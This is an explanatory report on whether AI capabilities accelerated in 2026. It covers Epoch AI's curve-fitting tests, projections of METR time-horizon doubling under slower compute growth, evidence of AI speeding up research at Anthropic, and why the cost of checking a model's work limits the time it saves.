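Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had changed pace on four measures. One was Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The others were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, used each to predict the next six months, and then repeated the test with more data. This test is stricter than Ge and colleagues' because it checks each curve against data that wasn't used to fit it.

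Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

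The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where developers can train models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The acceleration may be much weaker in fields where answers are harder to check.

### If computing power grows more slowly

An online essay, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small. By November 2026, METR's figures showed no such slowdown.

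Training compute as a whole may also grow more slowly as runs reach their longest useful length and chips become scarce. A simple estimate of the effect assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months when training compute grows fivefold a year, as it does today, and that the logarithm of the horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The last column instead assumes that half of progress comes from better methods and continues even if compute growth slows.

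| Yearly growth in training compute | Doubling time if all progress depends on compute (months) | Doubling time if half does (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (present trend) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2.5-fold (growth limited to that of chip sales) | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.49-fold (spending stays flat) | 14.5 | 5.8 |

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 2.6 doublings, which would take nine or ten months at the present pace and a little over three years in the table's worst case. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so the middle column may be closer to the truth. In all of these cases, growth slows but does not stop.

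### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems could offset slower growth in computing power by doing more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3 and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. If METR is right, AI's help and other inputs have so far more than made up for any fall in research productivity.

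In chip research, each 1% gain in density made further research about 0.2% less productive. If the same relation held for AI's time horizon, a tenfold gain would cut research productivity by 37%. A tenfold gain takes about a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so effective research effort would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to maintain that pace. If effort stayed constant, the doubling time would lengthen to 7.2 months in about two years. Nobody has established that AI research follows this relation, so this only illustrates how quickly a very fast trend could use up a one-time boost.

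Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data that METR did publish and found that they also fit well with a one-off jump for Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Part of the doubling may therefore come from a bigger model rather than faster research.

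Lifland and colleagues nevertheless treat the assessment as their most important new evidence. They now forecast that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI ones. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. Their new forecast therefore relies heavily on a partly hidden study of a single company.

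A small experiment gives more direct evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, so it provides little evidence about whether the newer model helps people choose what to research.

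### Work that is hard to check

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

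METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results show a lower level of ability, not a stall.

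*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the internal time horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend put the same models' horizons at more than six hours, which is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

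Naam had to convert scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons, which adds error, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems might explain part of the gap, but a gap of more than thirtyfold is still a strong reason not to treat METR's 27 hours as the length of an ordinary job that a company can hand to AI.

### Why better models may not save time

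The value of an AI model depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a task takes an expert *T* hours, checking the model's answer takes *c* hours, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. If the expert redoes every failed task, the average time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, and a model succeeds at it half the time. If checking the model's work takes one hour, the expert spends six hours on average, including redoing the task when the model fails. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to eleven, and the expert would be better off without AI. Raising the success rate to 80% cuts these averages to three and eight hours. The same model can therefore save a programmer with automatic tests most of a working day while saving a research manager very little.

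Amdahl's formula for adding processors also applies to jobs that mix different kinds of work. If a researcher spends half their time on judgement that AI can't help with, AI can at most double their output, however long its time horizon becomes. A company's gains from AI could therefore level off while benchmark scores keep rising. Firms that have barely begun to use today's models could also keep gaining for years after the models stop improving, as they find more work for them.
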